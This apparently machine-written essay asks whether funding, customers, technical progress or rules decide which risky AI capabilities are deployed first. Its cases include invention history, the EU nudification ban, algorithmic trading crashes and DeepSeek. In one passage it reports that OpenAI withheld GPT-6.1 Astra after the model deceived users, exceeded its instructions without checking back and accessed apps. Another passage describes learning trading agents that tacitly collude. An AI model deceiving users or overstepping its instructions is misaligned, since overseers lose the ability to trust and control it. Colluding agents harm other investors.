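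These cases support the customer view, but in all of them money was fairly easy to find. Vaccine makers were often large companies, and an artificial limb needed little more than a workshop. James Hanger, who was injured in the first skirmishes of the Civil War, designed and produced a limb within six months. A start-up that needs $60 million and twelve years might fail to raise the money even with a buyer waiting.

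In other cases the supply of money changes while customers stay the same. The 1979 change in pension rules increased the supply and led to more patents. The collapse of internet shares in 2000 reduced it. *Propagation of Financial Shocks* looks at companies outside information technology whose investors also owned internet start-ups. After the crash, their chances of raising further money fell significantly more than those of similar companies with other investors. A firm developing a medical device, for example, had the same potential customers as before, but its investors were in trouble.

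That result is good evidence that the source of money matters to a particular company. It is weaker evidence that the source matters to a whole capability, because a competitor with luckier investors might have served the same customers at about the same time. Extra money seems to achieve less when investment grows faster than demand. Gompers and Lerner believe that venture capital has a powerful effect on innovation on average but can become much less effective when a boom overfunds particular sectors.

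The best test of this view for risky AI would be a product that gains investors while governments are restricting its buyers. If the product spreads anyway, investment may be enough to get it deployed, and if it stalls, customers were probably essential. Surveillance offers cases close to both new demand and investment under restriction. Chinese police contracts created new buyers for facial recognition, and investors still backed spyware firms after the United States had begun to restrict them.

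### Products that lost money for years

The best objection to the view that customers decide what gets built is that some AI was developed for years before anyone would pay for it. Google began work on driverless cars in 2009, nearly a decade before Waymo charged its first passengers. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and released its first commercial product in 2020.

Defenders of the view can reply that it holds even when the customers are only expected. New drugs take 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that companies respond to changes in demand 10 to 20 years ahead. Google could similarly forecast demand, because people were already paying for taxis.

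The reply works less well for OpenAI, because in 2015 nobody could have estimated the demand for chatbots from a population table or a list of taxi fares. If any hunch about future demand counts as a customer, then every investment follows customers and the view can't be wrong. We can test the view only when someone could have observed the demand independently of the investment, as with an ageing population or a signed contract. By that standard, funders deserve much of the credit for the early general-purpose models, and customers became more important after ChatGPT.

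Character.AI doesn't fit the customer view well either, since its investors covered the losses while millions of people used it, mostly for free.

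## The views that technical progress or rules set the order

The two remaining views give funding a smaller role. One is that technical progress sets the order of deployment, whoever pays. The other is that rules do, including laws, lawsuits and companies' own release decisions.

### Simultaneous invention

The oldest evidence for the technical view is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 examples and concludes that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, gives some famous cases. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray, who had invented his own telephone, and Kilby and Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

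If a rival is only hours or months behind, refusing to fund one inventor achieves very little. The jet engine is a good test because its two inventors worked independently and had different backers. Investment bankers in London invested in Frank Whittle's company, while the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel paid Hans von Ohain in Germany. Britain and Germany then sent their first jet fighters on operations within weeks of each other in the summer of 1944. But by then both governments were paying for the work and wanted faster fighters, so having the same kind of customer could also explain the timing.

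The 1922 list has had its critics. Schmookler, the economist who argued that markets govern invention, objected that such lists put quite different inventions under one name. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that luck could produce a similar pattern. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples, and more than one person can reach for the same apple. The chance that exactly k people choose a given apple is about

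1 / (e × k!)

where e is about 2.718. Two people would choose the same apple in about 184 cases and three people in about 61. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 179 double discoveries and 51 triple ones, which is fairly close. In Price's example, though, nobody reaches for about 368 of the apples. A long list of simultaneous inventions is therefore compatible with inventors missing more than a third of what they could have found, and funders may well influence which third.

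Nobody can list the inventions that were never made, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history again and getting the same result. Kelly also repeats a count of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. The count is strong evidence about how inventions come to be demonstrated, but much weaker evidence about how they come to be deployed. Edison had a better bulb, but he also had wealthy investors who helped pay for generating stations and wiring, without which few households could have used an electric bulb.

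### Many skills from one training run

Supporters of the technical view can make an argument from general-purpose models that Ogburn and Thomas couldn't. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI described an Astra model, from its most capable line, as state of the art in computer use, browsing, professional work, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. An accountant who subscribes for help with spreadsheets also helps pay for cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls increased computing the key to AI progress, and most of that computing isn't reserved for one skill.

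If skills mostly come from general ability, funders have little control over the order in which they appear. Suppose a model's general ability rises by 10 points a year, and it needs 30 points to find serious software flaws and 50 to design a virus. It would be able to find the flaws in year 3 and design a virus in year 5. Extra spending on general ability would bring both skills forward but wouldn't change their order. To get virus design first, a funder would have to pay for specialised training worth more than 20 points on that skill alone.

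Funders' indifference is also much more dangerous when a capability is a by-product. A dangerous drug or missile usually stays unbuilt if nobody funds it, but a by-product capability exists unless somebody pays to remove it or block its use, and a company gets little revenue from doing that.

### How long a rich payer keeps its lead

The technical view also gains support from falling costs. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a task costs C today and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, someone with a budget of B can afford it after

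t = ln(C/B) / ln(f) years

If the computing cost of a task falls 13-fold a year, a small group with $10,000 has to wait 2.7 years to do what costs a large company $10 million today.

How fast prices fall depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark, MATH 500, and 3.23-fold on a harder one, AIME 2024. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

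| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $3.1m | $960,000 | 5.9 |
| 13-fold | $770,000 | $59,000 | 2.7 |
| 24.5-fold | $410,000 | $17,000 | 2.2 |

At these rates, a payer with a thousand times as much money gets a head start of roughly two to six years. The lead may be shorter for ordinary chatbot skills. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures.

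These figures measure the price of running models, and somebody has to pay for the first model with a given capability before that price can start to fall. Falling prices are therefore better evidence of how quickly a capability spreads than of which capability comes first. The figures also apply mainly to software. Epoch AI expects the physical side of scientific research to have advanced proportionally less than the digital side by 2030, so a group that can afford the model may still be unable to afford the laboratory.

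### Somebody chose to pay

The main reply to the technical view is that general-purpose models exist because investors chose to fund them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 23 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. Without investors willing to cover such bills, the models and their capabilities would have come later.

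Companies also choose what the models practise. They pay for coding examples and for programming exercises that a computer can mark, partly because programmers are good customers. A model that can write and repair software is close to being able to find flaws in it, so its hacking skills may be a by-product of the coding practice the company chose to pay for. If the company had spent the same money on practice with nursing records, the model would presumably have developed different additional skills.

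This reply is convincing about when the whole bundle of skills arrives, but less so about the order of skills within it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Few people buy code-breaking, and it would be surprising if all three companies had made it a funding priority.

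However, the three companies compete for the same customers, hire from the same pool of researchers and probably buy similar training data. Similar incentives could have given their models similar skills. Separating the explanations would require a leading general-purpose model paid for by a funder with different goals, such as a health agency, and no such model exists. For now, the incentive explanation seems strongest for skills close to software engineering, which companies pay to improve, and weaker for skills with few paying users.

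### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

Even a funded capability can go unreleased. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back for directions. OpenAI presented the decision as its own, and no regulator is publicly known to have ordered it.

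OpenAI was under commercial pressure to launch GPT-6.1. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reports that OpenAI said at the start of September that GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. The company released two more models later that month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that GPT-6.1 was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, which is a large part of what businesses are paying for. There was also pressure against launching. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as part of a broader industry push to slow work on autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

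This is reasonable evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that release decisions set the order in which capabilities arrive. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions endangers customers as well as outsiders, so OpenAI had an ordinary business reason to hold it back, and the customer view would predict the same decision. The delay was also short. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and by 17 November Epoch AI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on real work, so customers waited perhaps a month or two for a better model.

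A company that holds something back also depends on its rivals to do the same. Google kept its conversational model from the public, but its rivals didn't hold theirs back.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

"Nudification" apps turn a photograph of a person into a fake nude. That person is usually neither the buyer nor the seller, so the apps are a clearer case of a risky capability than a companion chatbot. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned placing such systems on its market, putting them into service or using them, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban covers realistic intimate or sexual images, video and audio of an identifiable person made without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, adds that providers need adequate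 safeguards against such material before putting an AI system on the EU market.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains. A fine should deter an operator whose only concern is money if

q × F > π

where q is the chance of having to pay, F is the fine and π is the profit from carrying on. A website that expects to make €2 million would need to see more than a 5.7% chance of paying €35 million. An anonymous operator outside Europe may think the real chance is close to zero. A company with €100 billion in turnover and offices in Dublin could owe €7 billion, and it can't disappear.

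Results from the ban's first day fit that arithmetic. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites were still up that afternoon. The one that appeared to be down was subject to Estonian law. Together the sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban fairly, though, especially as the Commission is taking comments on its guidelines until 8 January 2027.

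The money working against the ban came from customers and from larger companies that earned revenue from the trade. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 advertisements for these tools on Meta's platforms in 2025 and found that X was charging a popular one for a blue badge. Most investors would presumably refuse to back these sites, but that makes little difference because anyone can cheaply adapt an existing image model without venture funding.

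That is also why, on the day the ban began, the Commission asked three intermediaries, Google, Apple and Meta, what they were doing to stop the apps spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks. The underlying models are harder to control. The Next Web describes an audit by the research group AI Forensics of Hugging Face, a site where people share models and run them in small online apps. Only 3% of the audited apps moderated their own output, even though Hugging Face's rules already forbid nonconsensual sexual images.

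Rules therefore seem to work best on capabilities that still need a large, identifiable company. Falling costs leave fewer of these capabilities every year. A ban that could have stopped almost everyone when a tool cost $10 million to run may stop only people who obey the law once it costs a few thousand dollars.

### Withheld findings in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They also said they were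 strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies made these choices in close consultation with the US government. Accounts differ on how far the government pushed them. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, that it's unclear whether all of them did, and that officials have rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, has disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

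The most obvious funding pressure was that the companies needed to earn money from the models that made the discoveries. They have spent enormous sums on these models, and each extra safeguard or month of delay reduces what they can sell. Publishing the attacks would also have impressed other researchers and probably customers. But the companies had strong reasons for caution, because their own systems rely on the same cryptography. They had planned to switch to the newer standards in several years, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

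Withholding findings from the public also doesn't stop a government from using them. An intelligence agency would highly value a working attack, and the companies told the US government before anyone else. There is no public evidence that any agency has used the findings, but there probably wouldn't be any if one had.

Of the three cases, this one best supports the technical view. Two companies found weaknesses separately within the same few months, so others may soon do the same. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument suits companies that want to continue the research, although it may be right. VandeHei writes that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing. If an attack needed $1 billion of computing today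 and the 13-fold yearly fall applied to it, the same attack would cost about $77 million in a year's time.

So the secrecy is useful mainly because it gives banks, websites and governments time to replace the vulnerable systems, and they have some idea of what to replace. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk. Both methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

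### Do rules arrive too late?

Rules can hardly determine which capabilities come first if lawmakers write them only after the harm. Nudification is a good example. AlgorithmWatch quotes a report in *Der Spiegel* that people used AI in 2024 to create naked images of girls and young women at more than 500 South Korean schools and universities. In late December 2025 the chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features, and users of X shared what *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) calls an "avalanche" of sexualised fakes. Investigations into X began almost at once under existing law, but the new ban didn't apply for another eleven months. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who steered the change, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived gap in the law.

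A rule that comes too late for one product can still be in place before the next product of the same kind. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and that law has been in place for every new American drug since. Similarly, the EU ban may have little effect on existing sites but more on a large company deciding whether to add a similar feature to its chatbot.

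General-purpose models make it harder for rules to set the order, because a new skill can arrive in an update to a product already on sale. Drug companies must apply for approval of each new medicine, but an AI company doesn't need permission to make its chatbot better at chemistry unless the government examines each model before release. VandeHei's report suggests that the NSA has secretly begun to do something like that. If so, rules may already influence the order more than outsiders can tell.

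### What would count against each view

The technical view can be proved wrong only if feasibility is measured independently of whether a capability has arrived. Cost could serve as that measure. If two harmful capabilities are equally cheap to build and run, but one comes into use ten years before the other, feasibility can't explain the gap. The view would also be weakened if a funder cancelled a promising programme and nobody else produced the result for a decade, or if general-purpose models gained dangerous skills only where a company had paid for specialised training in those skills. Cancelled programmes would be weaker evidence against the view if rival funders repeatedly produced the same results within a year or two.

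The EU ban will test the view that rules set the order. About a sixth of October's visits to the ten leading nudification sites came from the EU. If the share is still about a sixth at the end of 2027, and software that disguises a visitor's location doesn't account for it, the ban will have done little to restrict use. Company restraint would look weak if OpenAI released a model with the same faults as GPT-6.1 Astra as soon as a competitor pulled ahead. If researchers elsewhere publish the same cryptographic weaknesses before the middle of 2027, the secrecy will not have lasted long enough for the two companies to finish replacing their own systems.

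## Did trading profits put algorithms into use before safeguards existed?

A trading firm can pay for an algorithm from its own profits and start using it without customers, grants or outside investors. If the source of funding ever determines which capability is deployed first, algorithmic trading should be one of the clearest examples. The timing is also unusually well documented, because regulators investigated the worst accidents almost minute by minute.

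### Small edges, repeated

Computers can make money from an advantage too small to be of much use to a person. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) quote Robert Mercer, who helped run the fund manager Renaissance Technologies: "We're right 50.75 percent of the time." Mercer added that this was enough to make billions.

Suppose each trade wins or loses $1 and wins with probability p. Over n independent trades, the average profit is n(2p − 1) dollars and the standard deviation, which measures the usual effect of luck, is about √n. The profit is therefore larger than the luck by a factor of

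(2p − 1)√n

At Mercer's 50.75%, the ratio of expected profit to its standard deviation is 0.015√n, where n is the number of trades. A person who makes 20 trades a day, or 5,000 a year, has a ratio of about 1.1 and roughly a one-in-seven chance of losing money over the year. A computer that makes 100,000 trades a year has a ratio of 4.7 and about a one-in-a-million chance of losing money.

The computer's owner also finds out much sooner whether the edge is real. The expected profit reaches twice the standard deviation after about 18,000 trades, which take the computer nine weeks and the person three and a half years. In the earlier funding rule, T is a couple of months for the computer, so even a very impatient funder would pay.

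The calculation only works if the trades are independent. If one fault affects all of them at once, making more trades increases the loss.

### From quantitative funds to high-frequency trading

Edward Thorp, a mathematician who had worked out how to win at blackjack, co-founded one of the first quantitative funds in 1969, which used formulas and computers to find mispriced securities. The mathematician James Simons founded Renaissance in 1982, and the computer scientist David Shaw started D. E. Shaw in 1988.

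These funds began with money from outside investors, so money from owners and staff doesn't explain how quantitative trading started, though it explains more of the later growth. By about 2005, Renaissance had removed outside investors from its most profitable fund because its staff had become rich enough to supply all the money the fund could use.

High-frequency trading, the buying and selling of assets within fractions of a second, grew rapidly in the 2000s. American regulators contributed to this growth, mostly unintentionally. In 2001 share prices switched from sixteenths of a dollar to cents, which cut the margins that human dealers relied on. A 2005 regulation stopped trading venues from ignoring better prices displayed by competitors. That encouraged trading to spread across many venues, and firms could profit by being the first to notice when prices on two of them differed.

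Rules made this capability arrive sooner. Regulators wanted more competition between exchanges, but their rules also led to a race for speed.

### How a stale price makes money

Latency arbitrage is trading on a price that everyone can see is out of date, before the firm that posted it can change it. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) gives the example of a future in Chicago and a fund in New York that both track the S&P 500 share index. One day in August 2011, the future's price jumped by about 2.5 index points, and for a moment the fund's price did not change. Each fund share tracks a tenth of the index, so it was then worth about 25 cents more than its price.

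Suppose the share was worth $112.00 before the jump and $112.25 after it, and a market maker (a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell) was offering 1,000 shares at $112.01. Anyone who buys them at that price after the jump makes 24 cents a share, or $240, and the market maker loses the same amount.

The market maker sees the jump too and tries to cancel its offer. But if nine equally fast firms try to buy, the exchange receives ten messages and handles them one at a time, so the market maker has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time. Its average loss is $216 per jump. If a jump comes once for every 100 ordinary trades of this size, the market maker has to charge everyone else about 0.2 cents a share more to break even.

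Everyone in this example has the same information, so the profit goes to whoever is fastest. Each firm has to keep buying speed or lose its races, although they would all be better off if they all stopped. Budish and colleagues found that the typical opportunity in this pair of securities lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 but only 7 in 2011, while the typical profit on each one hardly changed. They estimated the total profit available from this pair at about $75 million a year.

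In 2010 Spread Networks finished an almost straight fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York, which cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. According to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, some trading firms reportedly paid as much as $300,000 a month to use it. At that price, twenty customers would have covered the construction cost in a little over four years. Microwave links overtook the cable sooner than that, cutting the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds by 2013.

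This is fairly good evidence for the customer view. Investors funded an expensive project because a few firms would obviously buy the result, even though saving three milliseconds was worth almost nothing to anyone else.

Budish and colleagues suggest that exchanges should collect orders and match them together, for example once a second. A firm with a one-millisecond advantage would then benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond or so before the match, so the advantage would be worth about a thousandth as much. Most big share markets still trade continuously during the day, and the firms that profit from the race have little reason to want a change.

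### How much the race is worth

For years nobody could measure these races properly, because ordinary market data leave out failed orders and so don't show who lost. Aquilina and colleagues could measure them because the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in British markets, used its legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's full message records. These contained about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, including those for failed orders.

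Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in the 100 largest British shares. The average share in that group had a race about once a minute, and the winner usually beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly after the loser's and won because of tiny random delays in the exchange's computers.

Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but together they were worth roughly £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this total to about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. I would treat the worldwide figure as a rough guess.

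 It applies nine weeks in London to markets with different rules, although it also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures.

Latency arbitrage costs an ordinary investor about 50p on a £10,000 trade. By that measure it is a nuisance, and a crash is the more serious danger.

### The case for fast traders

Defenders of high-frequency trading say it provides liquidity, the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares needs buyers, and fast firms post offers all day for a smaller margin than human dealers used to charge.

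Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has on the whole clearly reduced trading costs, but they note that most of the reduction seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. In the London races, the six leading firms provided about 42% of the liquidity and took about 80%. The researchers estimate that eliminating the races would make liquidity 17% cheaper for investors. The defence is therefore strong for computerised trading in general but much weaker for the last few microseconds of speed.

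Most high-frequency firms also have no duty to keep trading when prices are falling, so the liquidity can disappear when investors need it most.

### The flash crash and the market access rule

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9% on the day, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. In a joint report that September, the two federal market regulators traced the worst of the fall to a fund company that was using an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. Each minute, the algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

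High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Many other firms stopped trading, and a few shares sold for a penny. The futures market began to recover after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds.

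| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1987 | Share prices crash, and the official inquiry partly blames selling programs |
| October 1988 | Exchanges adopt market-wide trading halts |
| January 2010 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposes the market access rule |
| May 2010 | Flash crash |
| June 2010 | Exchanges start pausing individual large shares after a 10% move in five minutes |
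| November 2010 | The SEC adopts the market access rule |
| July 2011 | Brokers have to comply with most of the rule |
| August 2012 | Knight Capital's faulty orders |
| October 2013 | The SEC announces its first penalty under the rule |

Algorithms came into wide use before adequate safeguards did, though some safeguards existed by the flash crash of 2010. Market-wide trading halts had been in place since 1988, but the fall wasn't quite large enough to trigger them.

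The market access rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to block those that are obviously wrong or would exceed a preset financial limit. The SEC proposed it almost four months before the flash crash, so it didn't originate as a response to the crash. It probably wouldn't have prevented the crash either, since the fund company intended to sell and could afford to. The trading pauses for individual shares were a more direct response, and exchanges had them running within about six weeks.

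It's less clear that trading profits were to blame. The algorithm behind the big sale in 2010 belonged to a company that managed other people's savings, and the selling programs of 1987 mostly protected pension funds. High-frequency firms, which traded with their own money, made the 2010 crash worse, but customers paid for the algorithms that did the initial selling in both crashes.

### Knight Capital

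Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares, and much of its business was filling orders for other brokers' customers. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software malfunctioned for 45 minutes. The SEC (2013) traced the fault to an unused function that Knight had left in the software. Knight had broken the function in 2005 when it moved a section of code, then set it running by installing new code incorrectly in late July 2012.

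The software no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders, leaving Knight with several billion dollars of unwanted shares. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued the company within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

The market access rule, which was supposed to prevent this kind of accident, had been in force for about a year. Knight had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders going in. Its limits on total financial exposure weren't connected to the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

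Knight was primarily to blame, but the SEC's rule also had a weakness. It relied on each firm to build and review its own controls, and the SEC discovered that Knight's were inadequate only after they had failed. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident cost the firm, so it can't have added much to Knight's existing incentive to prevent such accidents.

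Knight's loss is a problem for the idea that firms trading with their own money will be careful because they suffer first. Knight bore nearly all of the loss, so it had both a strong financial reason and a legal duty to prevent it. An exchange or regulator that tested firms' controls before letting them trade might have caught the fault, but this would have slowed every software update.

### Traders that learn

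The next capability in this field is an AI agent that chooses its own trades, and regulators have become more worried about it over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are consistent because the first was about current use and the second was about what agents could do.

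Current use still looks modest. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, among British financial firms that completed a full survey in October, about 80% used agents to support human-controlled decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so few of these agents may be trading. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that human traders think agents are "a long way off" from replacing them, partly because an agent might go rogue. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but their employers would also have to pay for a rogue agent's losses.

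Regulators are trying to act early this time. In a letter, the Bank of England denied a parliamentary committee's accusation that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It said it was testing whether AI agents would sell together and deepen a fall in prices (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). It is also working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulated markets where AI agents manage portfolios. In a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said its rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). Officials are studying whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's report on the speech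 (2026).

If work on safeguards finishes in time, some will exist before AI agents trade on a large scale, whereas high-frequency trading became widespread before its safeguards existed. But a firm trading with its own money has little reason to tell anyone when it starts using agents.

### Collusion without an agreement

Researchers have a more specific worry, which is that learning algorithms may stop competing with one another. Suppose two traders know that a share selling at $100 is really worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by $1. If one buys x thousand shares and the other buys y thousand, the first trader's profit in thousands of dollars is

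x(10 − x − y)

If each trader buys the amount that earns it the most given what the other buys, both buy about 3,333 shares and make about $11,100 each. If both held back and bought 2,500, each would make $12,500. Either could then make about $14,100 by cheating and buying 3,750. But if the other trader then went back to 3,333 shares, two rounds of that would cost the cheat more than it had gained. Both can therefore keep holding back without any agreement. Holding back also leaves the price at $105 instead of about $106.67, so everyone else learns less about what the share is worth.

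In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji built a more realistic model of this kind and replaced the traders with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

Sometimes the threat of retaliation made the programs hold back, as in the example. In other simulations, they held back because of flawed learning. A program might try a large purchase, lose money through bad luck and never try it again. If all the programs learn this way, they all hold back. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that restraint based on retaliation requires fairly inefficient prices, while restraint based on shared mistakes can persist even in efficient markets.

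In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there isn't one. The distinction matters legally, because American law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement, but it matters less to the investors on the other side of the trades, who are worse off whatever the behaviour is called. A better reason for doubt is that the programs traded in a simulated market, and real firms might replace an algorithm that kept missing profitable trades.

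Shared mistakes could also cause a crash. Mercer's arithmetic depends on errors being independent, and so does the idea that one trader's foolish sale is another's bargain. If many firms build their agents on the same few general-purpose models, the agents may all make the same error at once.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

Trading profits have also paid for general-purpose AI. In the mid-2010s, Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative fund manager that bought thousands of Nvidia chips to train its trading models. In 2023, he used High-Flyer's money and chips to start DeepSeek. DeepSeek didn't need a business plan that would satisfy a venture fund, and in January 2025 it let anyone download R1, a model that works through problems step by step.

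High-Flyer's money probably didn't change which capabilities came first, since OpenAI had shown a model of the same type as DeepSeek's R1 four months earlier. The money had more effect on access because R1 was free to copy and adapt, although companies with other kinds of funding were also giving models away.

Own-account money was enough to start DeepSeek, but in 2026 it turned to outside investors. According to sources cited by Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June, including around 20 billion from Liang himself. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

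A much larger round followed in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists investors from company filings, including the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the amount, but earlier reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan. That fits the filings, in which the new investors' investment vehicle holds 17.3% of a company worth about 615.5 billion yuan. TMTPost, a Chinese technology site, cites foreign reports that technology companies supplied 41.9% of the money, state investors 27% and venture funds 26.5%.

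Within about three years, DeepSeek, which began on trading income, had taken money from most of the other kinds of funder. Liang's own investment should help him keep control of its direction for now. The new investors will presumably want revenue at some point, and DeepSeek may then have to pursue goals besides intelligence.

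## Would AI hacking tools have come without dedicated money?

Trading firms paid for trading algorithms for their own use, but it's harder to say who paid for AI that can break into computers. DARPA held two contests for machines that find and repair security flaws, with about $33 million in prizes. Over the same decade, AI companies spent billions on general-purpose models. By 2026 those models were very good at hacking, although most customers wanted help with other work. If the models would have gained that skill without the dedicated money, the money had little effect on when they gained it.

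### The same skill in attack and defence

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make a program do what its owner doesn't want, such as reveal private data. Finding one means showing that it exists. Exploiting it means building a working attack, and patching it means changing the code so that the attack fails and everything else still works.

Attackers and defenders both have to find the flaw. OpenAI points out that someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be planning to fix them or to exploit them. A working attack also helps defenders test a patch, because they can rerun the attack and see whether it fails. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, and reports that the improvements that made the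 model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

An attacker has an advantage over an equally skilled defender because the attacker can succeed with a single unpatched flaw, while the defender has to patch every serious one and get users to install the patches.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

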